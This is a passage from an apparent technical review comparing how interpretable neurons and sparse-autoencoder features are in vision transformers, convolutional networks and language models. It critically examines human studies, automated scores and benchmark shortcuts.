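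The 19 units tested were class outputs, not neurons inside the network, so the experiment is weaker evidence for an architecture effect than it looks. Each unit gives the score for one ImageNet category, such as peacock, llama or broccoli. Training with labels assigns these meanings in advance, in the same way for every architecture. A ViT's peacock output is meant to respond to peacocks even if the hidden neurons are polysemantic, so the experiment can't show whether they are.

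The experiment mainly tests whether synthetic images show people which parts of a photograph matter for a category. The result depends on how well the visualization method suits the network, and MACO seems to suit some networks better than others. Fel and colleagues gave MACO images to six other classifiers, which recognized the intended category in 82% to 97% of the images made from a ResNet and 48% to 84% of those made from the ViT. All six classifiers were convolutional, which may have favoured the ResNet's images. But images made from a second ViT, FlexiViT, were recognized 64% to 96% of the time, so image quality also varies between ViTs.

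Poor visualizations can't fully explain the ViT's lower score, because the reported difference is an average that includes people who saw no reference images. Their answers depended only on the photographs and the position of the squares, and that position matters a great deal. In a pilot that placed the second square where it raised the activation most, often on the background, people without references were right 83% of the time. If the part of a photograph that affected the ViT most was less obvious to a person than the part that affected ResNet50 most, the ViT's trials would be harder whatever people saw beforehand.

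Fel and colleagues compared two statistical models, one in which visualizations help equally for every network and one in which the benefit can differ. The two fitted almost equally well, and they chose the first, which is simpler. It estimates the ViT's disadvantage as a single number for all four groups, so the analysis can't show whether that disadvantage comes from the choice of photographs and squares, from how the ViT classifies images, or partly from the synthetic images.

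## Automated scores across hundreds of image models

Human judges are too expensive for a large comparison. The 2023 experiment on nine networks cost at least $12,000 for 767 units. A year later, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program and scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The scoring took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. They estimate that paying people to do it would have cost more than a billion dollars.

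### How the score works

Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) comes from a program doing the forced-choice task. The program gets the same images as a participant: the high-activation references E⁺, the low-activation references E⁻, and the two queries, q⁺ and q⁻. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images are. DreamSim outputs a cosine similarity between −1 and 1.

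Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and the nine images in a set. For each query, the program calculates how much closer it is to the high-activation references than to the low-activation ones:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials. The constant α sets how confident the program is. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to the human scores of a random 5% of the units from 2023, which gave α = 0.16.

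The formula can't be right as printed. Two cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4, and with a multiplier of 0.16 the formula gives a probability of no more than about 0.65. Yet some groups of units have an average MIS of 0.99. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, has the same formula, also with 0.16. The actual calculation most likely divides by 0.16.

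Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the high-activation references and 0.25 to the low-activation ones, while q⁻ has 0.25 and 0.35. Then Δ₊ = 0.25, Δ₋ = −0.10, and Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 0.35. Multiplying this difference by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.51, hardly better than guessing, while dividing it by 0.16 gives 0.90, which is typical of the published scores.

The MIS has the same baseline problem as the human experiments, because it gives both sets of references equal weight. In the example, 0.25 of the difference comes from the high-activation references and 0.10 from the low-activation ones. If the high-activation references had been useless, the remaining 0.10 would still have produced a score of 0.65.

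### How well it matches people

Across individual units, the MIS correlates with the human scores at 0.80. The human scores are noisy because only about 30 people judged each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this noise would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82.

The correlation between average scores for whole networks is even higher, at 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The human data cover 14 conditions, because the 2023 study tested two of the nine networks in several settings. The plotted averages run from about 0.6 to 0.9, although people scored around 80% on every network in the standard task, so the plot probably includes the harder settings. If so, a measure could get a high correlation just by giving lower scores to settings with less extreme images, which are harder for people.

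When LPIPS, an older similarity measure, replaces DreamSim, the correlation across units drops to about 0.5, but the correlation across networks stays at 0.98. A measure can therefore be poor at judging units and still do very well in the comparison across networks, so that comparison provides little assurance that the MIS can rank networks whose human scores are close.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on units they hadn't yet judged. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high group's MIS averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet. The 236 people they then recruited for the task did significantly better on the high group than on random units and significantly worse on the low group, with scores close to the predictions.

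This is strong evidence that the MIS can identify units that people will find easy or hard. However, both networks are convolutional. For ViTs, the only check is against the units from 2023, which could easily miss a small bias for or against ViTs.

### A narrow range and a long tail

Nearly all of the 835 models come from timm, a public library of image networks. The models' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet, the network in which researchers first studied curve detectors, has the highest average. Most models score close to their neighbours in the ranking, but the gaps are larger at the two ends.

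The best units score around 0.95 in every model, but the scores of the worst units vary from model to model. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two clusters, and the lower one is just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a subset of uninterpretable units could explain most of the differences between the models' averages.

Some of these units may not be fair tests of interpretability. The four models with the widest spread are three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer, all relatives of MLP-Mixer, and the researchers show one of the lowest-scoring units from each. Three of the four units come from layers that mix information across patches. A unit in such a layer corresponds to an image position or a combination of positions, so there is no reason to expect it to stand for fur or the colour red. The fourth comes from an MLP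 that mixes channels, like the MLP in a ViT, so ordinary hidden neurons can score badly too.

The survey is therefore a poor test of whether attention harms interpretability. It includes three versions of MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, but if an average combines units from both kinds of layer, it can't show whether Mixer's channel-mixing neurons are more interpretable than a ViT's.

### The nine networks again

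The survey marks the positions of the nine networks that people had judged. The table ranks them against each other, with 1 as the highest. The middle column uses less extreme queries, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations. The last column ranks the networks by the score that 5% of their units fall below.

| Network | Average MIS | Average MIS, less extreme queries | Worst units |
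|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The same three networks are at the bottom in every column, and one of them, ConvNeXt, is convolutional, so convolution alone does not seem to be enough to make units interpretable. ConvNeXt ranks next to the ViTs, whose block design and training recipe it largely shares, and not near the other convolutional networks. This suggests that one or more of the shared properties lowers the score, though the ranking can't show which.

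The human scores for these networks were too close to support much of a conclusion. The MIS removes most of the error from sampling a few dozen units, but the comparison is still limited because it includes only one ConvNeXt and two ViTs, and the networks contribute different kinds of layer.

The human experiments tested less extreme queries only on ResNets, but the MIS rankings also cover ViTs. Both ViTs rank near the bottom with either kind of query, so the rankings show no sign that ViTs fall much further behind on more ordinary images.

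CLIP's two encoders come closest in the survey to a comparison of architectures with the training held constant. OpenAI trained its original ResNet and ViT encoders on the same captioned images, so if the survey used those, neither the data nor the task explains why the ResNet ranks second and the ViT last. The ordinary ResNet-50 also ranks above ViT-B/32. But ranks don't show the size of a difference, and the averages for all 835 models span only about 0.11, so second place and last can differ by no more than that.

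The CLIP ResNet also scores higher on average than the ordinary ResNet-50. As in the human experiment, there is no sign that learning from captions makes units harder to interpret.

### Which units represent a ViT

It is unclear which ViT units the survey counted. Zimmermann and colleagues say they followed the 2023 study, but their description of its ViT layers conflicts with the study's own. Read literally, "the linear layers in each attention head" are the layers that compute queries, keys and values, which would exclude the MLP neurons that the comparison is about.

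The paper's examples don't fit either description well. To illustrate where the MIS differs from human results, it shows several units from the 2023 data, including two from ViTs. One is an output of an MLP layer in CLIP's ViT, and the other comes from a normalization layer in the ImageNet ViT. Neither is a hidden neuron, and neither layer has an activation function. So at least some of the ViT units in the human experiment were of a kind that puts a ViT at a disadvantage.

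If the survey has the same mixture, part of the ViTs' low ranking comes from the choice of units. The same could be true of ConvNeXt.

### Linear layers and convolutions

Among the layer types in the survey, linear layers score highest, followed by convolutions, batch normalization and layer normalization. The differences are small but statistically significant.

A high average for linear layers doesn't imply a high average for ViTs, because other architectures can use linear layers too. For example, programmers can use them for the hidden neurons of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. So although a linear layer in a transformer block takes input from only one position at a time, the high average doesn't by itself contradict the idea that convolution makes units interpretable.

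The two results are also compatible simply because a model's average score can combine different types of layers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a ViT's linear layers average 0.88 and its normalization layers 0.80, while a ResNet's convolutions average 0.87 and its normalization layers 0.86. If each layer type has the same number of units, the ViT averages 0.84 and the ResNet 0.865, even though the ViT's linear layers score higher than the ResNet's convolutions. Whether this happens in practice depends on which ViT layers the survey included.

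The comparison shows that units can score well without taking their inputs from a small neighbourhood, which is evidence against the strongest claims for locality. Architecture could still affect the scores, because a linear layer's inputs come from the rest of the network, which may use convolution.

Depth provides another test of locality, which predicts that transformers should have the most trouble in their early layers. For most types of layer, including layer normalization, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily, and drop again in the last tenth. Layer normalization is common in transformers and batch normalization in convolutional networks, yet the curves look similar. There is no sign of a special problem in early transformer layers, though the survey grouped the results by layer type and not by architecture. (Wider layers also tended to score higher,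 as superposition theory predicts.)

### Accuracy and training

More accurate networks tend to have lower scores. Across models, the correlation between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy is between −0.5 and −0.6, depending on the calculation method. This complicates comparing architectures, because the most accurate networks are also the recent ones, which tend to use transformer-style blocks, larger datasets and longer training.

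One way to take accuracy into account is to look at the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and MIS. These are some of them:

| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | convolutional | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | convolutional | 72.97% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | convolutional | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | modified ViT | 85.72% | 0.890 |
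| ViT-B/8 | ViT | 85.80% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | convolution, then attention | 88.06% | 0.864 |

(The published list also gives scores of 0.985 and 0.39 for two other models. Both are far outside the survey's range and must be misprints.)

EVA-02 scores only 0.018 below GoogLeNet, so a transformer can come close to the top. No convolutional network in the survey is both more accurate and more interpretable by this measure than EVA-02. These are the best results out of many models, so they don't show how a typical ViT compares with a typical convolutional network of the same accuracy. But they make it unlikely that giving up convolution necessarily lowers this score by much.

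Higher accuracy doesn't have to come with a much lower MIS. The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its average MIS is only 0.007 lower.

Training alone can change the score. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measured its MIS after each one. The average was above chance before training, when the units mostly responded to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after one epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

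This experiment keeps the architecture and the data fixed, so neither can explain the decline. It also suggests that the MIS partly measures how simple a unit's concept is. A unit that responds to blue images will score well, but one that responds consistently to a subtle concept may not. If ViTs and ConvNeXts learn more complex features than older networks, they could get lower scores without having more polysemantic neurons.

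### Units that different networks share

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, used the MIS to test whether interpretable units in one network have counterparts in another. They studied two convolutional networks (VGG-19 and ResNet-50) and two ViTs. For each unit, they found the strongest correlation, positive or negative, between its activations and those of any unit in a second network.

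Units with a higher MIS tended to have closer counterparts in all twelve ordered pairs of networks, including the eight that match a convolutional network with a ViT. At least some of the high-scoring units in ViTs therefore respond to much the same things as units in convolutional networks. That would be surprising if ViT neurons looked interpretable only because of the images researchers happened to show, but the comparison doesn't measure how many such units each network has.

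Zhou and Klindt also adapted the MIS to three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, using the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia as inputs. The scores were so close to the maximum that Zhou and Klindt had to report them on a different scale. The MIS can compare architectures on images, but its values for text aren't comparable with its values for images, so the high scores don't show that language models have cleaner neurons than image networks. Matching isolated words is a different task from matching photographs, and single-word inputs can't reveal whether a neuron depends on context.

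### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead describe each unit using only the images that activate it most. They crop each image to the part that matters for the unit and pass it through a model such as CLIP, which turns it into a vector. Averaging the vectors from about 30 images is enough to give a stable description of the unit.

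SemanticLens uses the same vectors to score interpretability. A unit has high clarity if the vectors of its images are similar to each other, and high polysemanticity if the images fall into groups with different meanings. Since neither measure uses low-activation images, SemanticLens avoids the MIS's baseline problem. The polysemanticity measure also comes closer to what researchers usually mean by a clean neuron. A unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars might score well on the MIS, but its images should fall into two obvious groups.

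Dreyer and colleagues found that units in ResNets were clearer than units in ViTs, and they attribute this to ReLU. However, they scored the penultimate layer, just before the classifier, which differs between the two architectures. In a ResNet, this layer contains channels that have just passed through a ReLU. In a ViT, it is normally the class token, read from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The ViT's hidden MLP neurons do pass through an activation function, but they are not in this layer.

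Theory gives the ReLU explanation some support. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best possible network devotes each neuron to exactly one underlying variable under conditions that include non-negative activations, pressure to keep activations small, and exactly as many neurons as variables. They then trained pairs of small networks on artificial data. The two networks in each pair were identical except that one ended in a ReLU and the other had no final activation function. When the variables were sparse and non-negative, the network with the ReLU gradually came to represent one variable per neuron. The other network recovered the same information but kept it mixed across neurons.

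This makes it plausible that a ResNet's penultimate layer is clearer than a ViT's because of the ReLU. If so, the difference comes from where activation functions are placed, not from convolution. It doesn't imply that a ViT's hidden neurons are unclear, since they have their own activation function, GELU. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to those neurons, though, because GELU allows small negative values. Real networks also probably have more features than neurons, which breaks another of the theorem's conditions.

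The cropping could also favour ResNets. SemanticLens normally finds the relevant part of an image by tracing the unit's activation back through the network. That method wasn't available for ViTs, so Dreyer and colleagues used enlarged maps of the unit's activation instead. If these maps are less precise, the crops will contain more irrelevant background and look less alike, even if the unit responds to a single thing.

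Two automated scores can rank the same pair of representations in opposite orders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses photographs of birds to compare the raw coordinates of DINO, an image network trained without labels, with features from a sparse autoencoder. In every layer tested, the raw coordinates did better on one score, while the autoencoder's features did better on another that relies on a language model's written explanations. A small advantage for ResNets on a single score is therefore weak evidence that their units are more interpretable, especially when the units being compared come from different kinds of layer.

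## Features recovered from vision transformers by sparse autoencoders

Most of the human and automated scores so far apply to units built into a network's architecture, such as channels and MLP neurons. A low score for such a unit could mean that the network lacks features people can understand, or that it has them but spreads each one over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help distinguish these possibilities because they look for features in any direction, whether or not it lines up with a neuron.

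### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the vector x of activations at one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. *From What to How* (2025), which applies SAEs to CLIP, writes this as

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. An SAE usually has several times more directions than x has coordinates, but only a few of the aᵢ are above zero for any one input.

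In a common version, the TopK SAE, the activations are

a = TopK(W(x − b))

The SAE multiplies x − b by a learned matrix W, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make ε as small as possible over many images. Training uses no labels and leaves the vision network unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and an image produces the activations (3, 4). An SAE could write this as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which needs two features. If it has also learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can write the same activations as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which needs one. That feature involves both neurons, while a feature with the direction (0, 1) would involve only the second.

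Rotating a layer's activations would change its neurons, but an SAE with its directions rotated the same way would reconstruct the activations just as well. An SAE can therefore show that a ViT has interpretable features without showing that any neuron is interpretable.

The features an SAE finds also depend on how many directions it has, on k, and on its random initialization. For each of six ViTs, Colin and colleagues trained two SAEs that differed only in their initialization. For DINOv2, 84% of the first SAE's features had a reasonably close match in the second, but for CLIP only 50% did. It is safer to treat the features as one useful description of a layer than as a complete inventory.

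### Annotated features in three vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of an ordinary ViT classifier, a CLIP encoder and DINOv2. They inspected 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories such as lines, colours, textures, objects and positions. For each feature, they looked at the patches that activated it most as well as the whole images.

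Features that respond to colours and lines are common in the early layers, and features that respond to objects are common in the later ones, much as in convolutional networks. Some of the early features are curve detectors like those in InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues tested them with artificial images of curves at many angles. Each detector in the ViT's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle.

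The researchers also traced how the network builds a detector for the upper half of a curve. Features for colour contrast feed a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector. The upper-half detector then combines curves with lines. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar way. They estimated these connections from gradients and did not rebuild the detectors by hand, so the evidence is weaker than for InceptionV1. Still, they found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP.

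Architecture does affect the features. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners that fit neatly inside a patch, but not to the same corners split across several patches. A convolutional channel applies its weights at closely spaced positions, so it should be less sensitive to where a corner falls. Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch whatever the image shows. The researchers attribute this to the position information that a ViT adds to its patches, and compare these features to position detectors in language models. All of these features, including the corner detector, are easy to describe, so this effect of architecture doesn't make them harder to interpret.

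Some features also affect the network's answers in the way their labels suggest. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and a graffiti feature contributes to the ViT's "freight car" score. Kim and colleagues found one such misleading feature for each of seven categories and switched it off. They measured how well the ViT's scores separated images of the category from images that contained only the misleading object, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). This is good causal evidence, but only for seven features chosen by hand.

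Therefore, if ViT neurons do turn out to be harder to interpret than convolutional channels, it is probably not because ViTs lack understandable features. A more likely reason is how those features line up with the neurons.

### What the raw neurons were

Kim and colleagues also compared their features with "raw neurons". They drew 640 examples per layer at random from the features and neurons and rated each as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen students with no expertise in the field did the same task. The researchers and the students both rated the features significantly higher than the raw neurons in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features represented things like vanishing points or the space between two objects.

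Whether these ratings are direct evidence that ViT neurons are polysemantic depends on what the paper means by a raw neuron, which it doesn't define. Its SAEs take the residual stream as input, and it describes them as splitting polysemantic neurons into features, so the raw neurons are almost certainly the coordinates of the residual stream. Unlike the hidden layer of an MLP, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the ratings provide almost no evidence about hidden MLP neurons, which are the ones that matter for the comparison with language models.

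The same problem affects a second test, in which the researchers built circuits from either features or raw neurons. They measured how much of the correct category's score each circuit preserved on its own and averaged the results across circuit sizes.

| Network | Circuits of features | Circuits of raw neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ViT classifier | 94.1% | 61.4% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% |

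Part of the advantage may come from the error term ε, which contains everything the SAE missed but can serve as a single node in a feature circuit. A circuit of neurons has no equivalent node.

### Single units and features in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger difference for CLIP's ViT-L/14. Its MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. DINOv2 turns each image into a vector, and the similarity s of two images is the cosine between their vectors. The score is an average over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

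score = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where ãₙ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That could not produce the published scores of up to 1.00, and the text describes a weighted average.)

In each of the four layers tested and in CLIP's final output, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.57 when the SAE had no more features than the layer had coordinates, and 1.00 in SAEs 64 times wider.

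The rescaling probably explains much of this gap. Suppose a coordinate ranges from −4 to 4 and is close to 0 for most images. After rescaling, an ordinary image has an activation of about 0.5, so a pair of ordinary images has a weight of about 0.25, compared with about 1 for a pair of top images. In a set of 50,000 images, pairs within the top 50 are about one in a million of all pairs. The score is then close to the average similarity of random images, even if the top 50 all show parrots. An SAE feature is exactly zero for most images, so only the images that activate it count. The score therefore favours rarely active units, which SAEs are designed to produce.

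A study with 71 people supports the score in a more limited way. Participants compared two sets of strongly activating images and chose the set that was more focused on one concept. Their choices matched the score in 79% of cases overall, 94% when the scores differed most, and 56% when they differed least. But participants saw only strongly activating images, so the study doesn't test how the score treats a coordinate that is moderately active on every image.

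The original units are again unsuitable for the comparison with language models, because they are coordinates of the class token in the residual stream or of CLIP's output vector.

Colin and colleagues' work contains another hint. In a pilot, 80 DINOv2 units scored an average of 0.556, where 0.5 is meant to be chance. The DINOv2 SAE features they tested later had a median score of 0.71. They call the pilot's units neurons in the appendix but features in the main text. If the units were last-layer neurons, like those in the main experiment, they were also residual-stream coordinates.

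### The same comparison in convolutional networks

A fairer comparison would use a layer whose units form a privileged basis. Zimmermann and colleagues made such a comparison in two convolutional networks, using the MIS to score both the original channels and SAE features.

In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the channels already had an average MIS of 0.912, and the SAE features scored about the same. The layer was also already fairly sparse, with about 75 channels active at a time. We would expect this if single channels already represented most of the layer's features, at least as far as the MIS can measure.

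In a layer of ResNet-50, by contrast, SAE features scored higher than the original channels. The channels averaged 0.854, while SAEs with ten times as many features averaged between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on how strongly training encouraged sparsity. The largest gain, 0.068, is more than half the range of average scores across all 835 models in the survey. Zimmermann and colleagues' summary of their exploratory test, that SAEs and the original layer show no systematic difference, fits GoogLeNet much better than ResNet-50.

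Convolution doesn't guarantee that features align with single channels. The test can't show why SAEs helped in one layer and not the other, because the two layers differ in depth, width and many other ways, and the MIS may also give simple features higher scores than complex ones.

Running this test on a ViT's hidden MLP neurons, after the GELU, would be more useful than any of the comparisons with residual-stream coordinates. If SAE features scored no higher than the neurons, the neurons would probably be about as clean as the features. A much higher score for the SAE features would suggest that the ViT spreads its features over many neurons.

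### Six vision transformers with different training

Colin and colleagues used SAEs to compare six ViTs. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were classifiers trained with labels. The other four were about the size of ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All six are transformers that process images, so differences between them can't come from convolution or from text input.

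For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the patches in the last layer, with ten times as many features as coordinates and 38 active at a time. Then, for each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three features that mattered most when a simple classifier used the model's output to recognize the photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. If the clicked point is more active than a fraction p of the photograph, and the average activation is higher than a fraction m of it, the score is

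s = 0.5p/m if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

With m = 0.7, a click at p = 0.91 scores 0.85. In a second task, participants described the feature in their own words. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were, and CLIP to measure how well the descriptions fitted the images. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

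| Model | Training | Localizability | Same clicks, other heatmaps | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 |

The localizability scores are medians, multiplied by 100. They span 15 points although the architecture and the type of data are nearly fixed, so training can apparently greatly affect how interpretable a ViT's features are. Researchers who compare one convolutional network with one ViT could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture.

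Colin and colleagues conclude that all four of the newer models are less interpretable than a classifier of the same size. The table supports this more strongly for SigLIP and DINOv2 than for CLIP and DINOv3. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over CLIP shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, and both CLIP and DINOv3 overtook ViT-S. However, the two classifiers do score higher on the descriptions, and those scores don't depend on where people clicked.

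The localizability score expected from a random click also differs slightly between models. A random click is equally likely to land at any value of p, so its expected score is 0.25m + 0.75(1 − m), or 0.75 − 0.5m, which equals 0.5 only when m = 0.5. If a feature is active in one small area, m is usually higher and a random click scores lower. But the models with the most concentrated features had the highest scores, so this difference can't explain their lead.

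ImageNet may have given the classifiers an advantage. The researchers used its photographs to train the SAEs and its categories to choose the features. A network trained on similar labels is likely to have last-layer features that fit those categories, while some of CLIP's features may be for memes or logos that ImageNet rarely shows. The models also learned from different datasets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data. Model size also affects the scores, since ViT-S and ViT-B differ by almost 6 points.

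SAE quality doesn't explain the ranking. SigLIP's SAE reproduced its activations best, accounting for 90% of the variation compared with only 72% for ViT-B's, yet SigLIP scored near the bottom. Using only features that reappeared in a second SAE changed each model's localizability by at most about 3 points.

CLIP's lower score is weak evidence for the prediction that learning from captions makes neurons more polysemantic. The score is for SAE features, and SAEs are supposed to separate features that share neurons, so it is a poor measure of how mixed the neurons are. Captions also aren't necessary for a low score, since DINOv2 scored low without learning from them.

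The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features' activations were within an image. Across the six models, concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.82 with agreement between descriptions. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2. This is some evidence that local responses help people understand a network, though the 2023 forced-choice study found little relationship between concentration and interpretability among units within convolutional networks. With only six ViTs, the correlations could also come from something else that varies with their training.

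## Neurons in networks trained on text

To measure how modality affects interpretability within transformers, we also need to know how interpretable neurons are in transformers trained on text. Early claims about language models were based on researchers' impressions, but since 2023 several groups have scored the interpretability of these models' MLP neurons. Most test how well a written description of a neuron predicts its activations.

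### Predicting activations from a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 first read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The neuron's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation was no help.

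The choice of text matters because most neurons are rarely active. In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on this work, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that GPT-4 based each explanation on the top 20 of 50,000 passages. A random sample of text might hardly activate the neuron, so Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mixture of top and random passages. This raised the scores, but they were still low.

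OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. The trend with depth is a little surprising, because Elhage and colleagues had the impression that neurons in the first MLP layer were often extremely polysemantic. Perhaps many early neurons respond to particular tokens, which are easy to describe even when there are several.

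A low score can come from a polysemantic neuron, a bad explanation or a bad prediction. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, so some neurons may be more interpretable than their scores suggest. Bills and colleagues also looked for explainable directions in the same network, starting with random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on the mixture of top and random passages, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147.

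This shows that the method can give high scores on this kind of text, so a weak explainer or predictor can't be the only reason neurons score poorly. But the comparison exaggerates how badly neurons do, because it compares directions chosen for high scores with an average over all neurons. It also doesn't show how many high-scoring directions the layer has.

High explanation scores are questionable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each GPT-2 XL neuron responded to all the text that fitted GPT-4's explanation of it and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected the model's use of the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. The figure of about 1,000 well-explained neurons is therefore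 not a reliable count of neurons with a single meaning.

### Shortcuts in the scoring data

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) reports that a rule can beat GPT-4 on this benchmark without using the explanations or the text. For each neuron, the released data list first the five passages that activated it most, then the other passages. The rule predicts that the neuron is active throughout the first five and inactive everywhere else. On a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, its average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

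GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut. The shortcut matters because it shows how much of the score a predictor can get just by knowing which passages are the active ones. Chen separates this from the ability to predict individual tokens with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b ηη̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' average activations. η and η̂ measure how much the actual and predicted activations differ from one passage to another. A predictor given every passage's true average but no information about its tokens would score η, which averaged 0.288.

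For GPT-4, r_w averaged 0.143 and η̂ averaged 0.296. Putting these averages into the formula gives roughly 0.13 for the first term, so most of GPT-4's 0.160 seems to come from predicting tokens within a passage. GPT-4's explanations therefore contain some information, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing what a predictor could score by other means. The forced-choice task with images has a similar problem, since people scored above chance with uninformative references.

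Scores also depend on the predictor. Chen gave the same explanations and passages to two models. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers, scored 0.197, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, scored 0.125. The neurons were the same for both, so differences of several hundredths between studies may come from the predictor rather than the neurons. When Chen shuffled the explanations between neurons, Jev's score fell to 0.017.

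Chen found a more obvious shortcut in fuzzing, a task researchers often use to score SAE features. A language model reads an explanation of a feature and a short passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, the passages that activated a feature usually had the strongest activation at the central token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the central token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had done the task.

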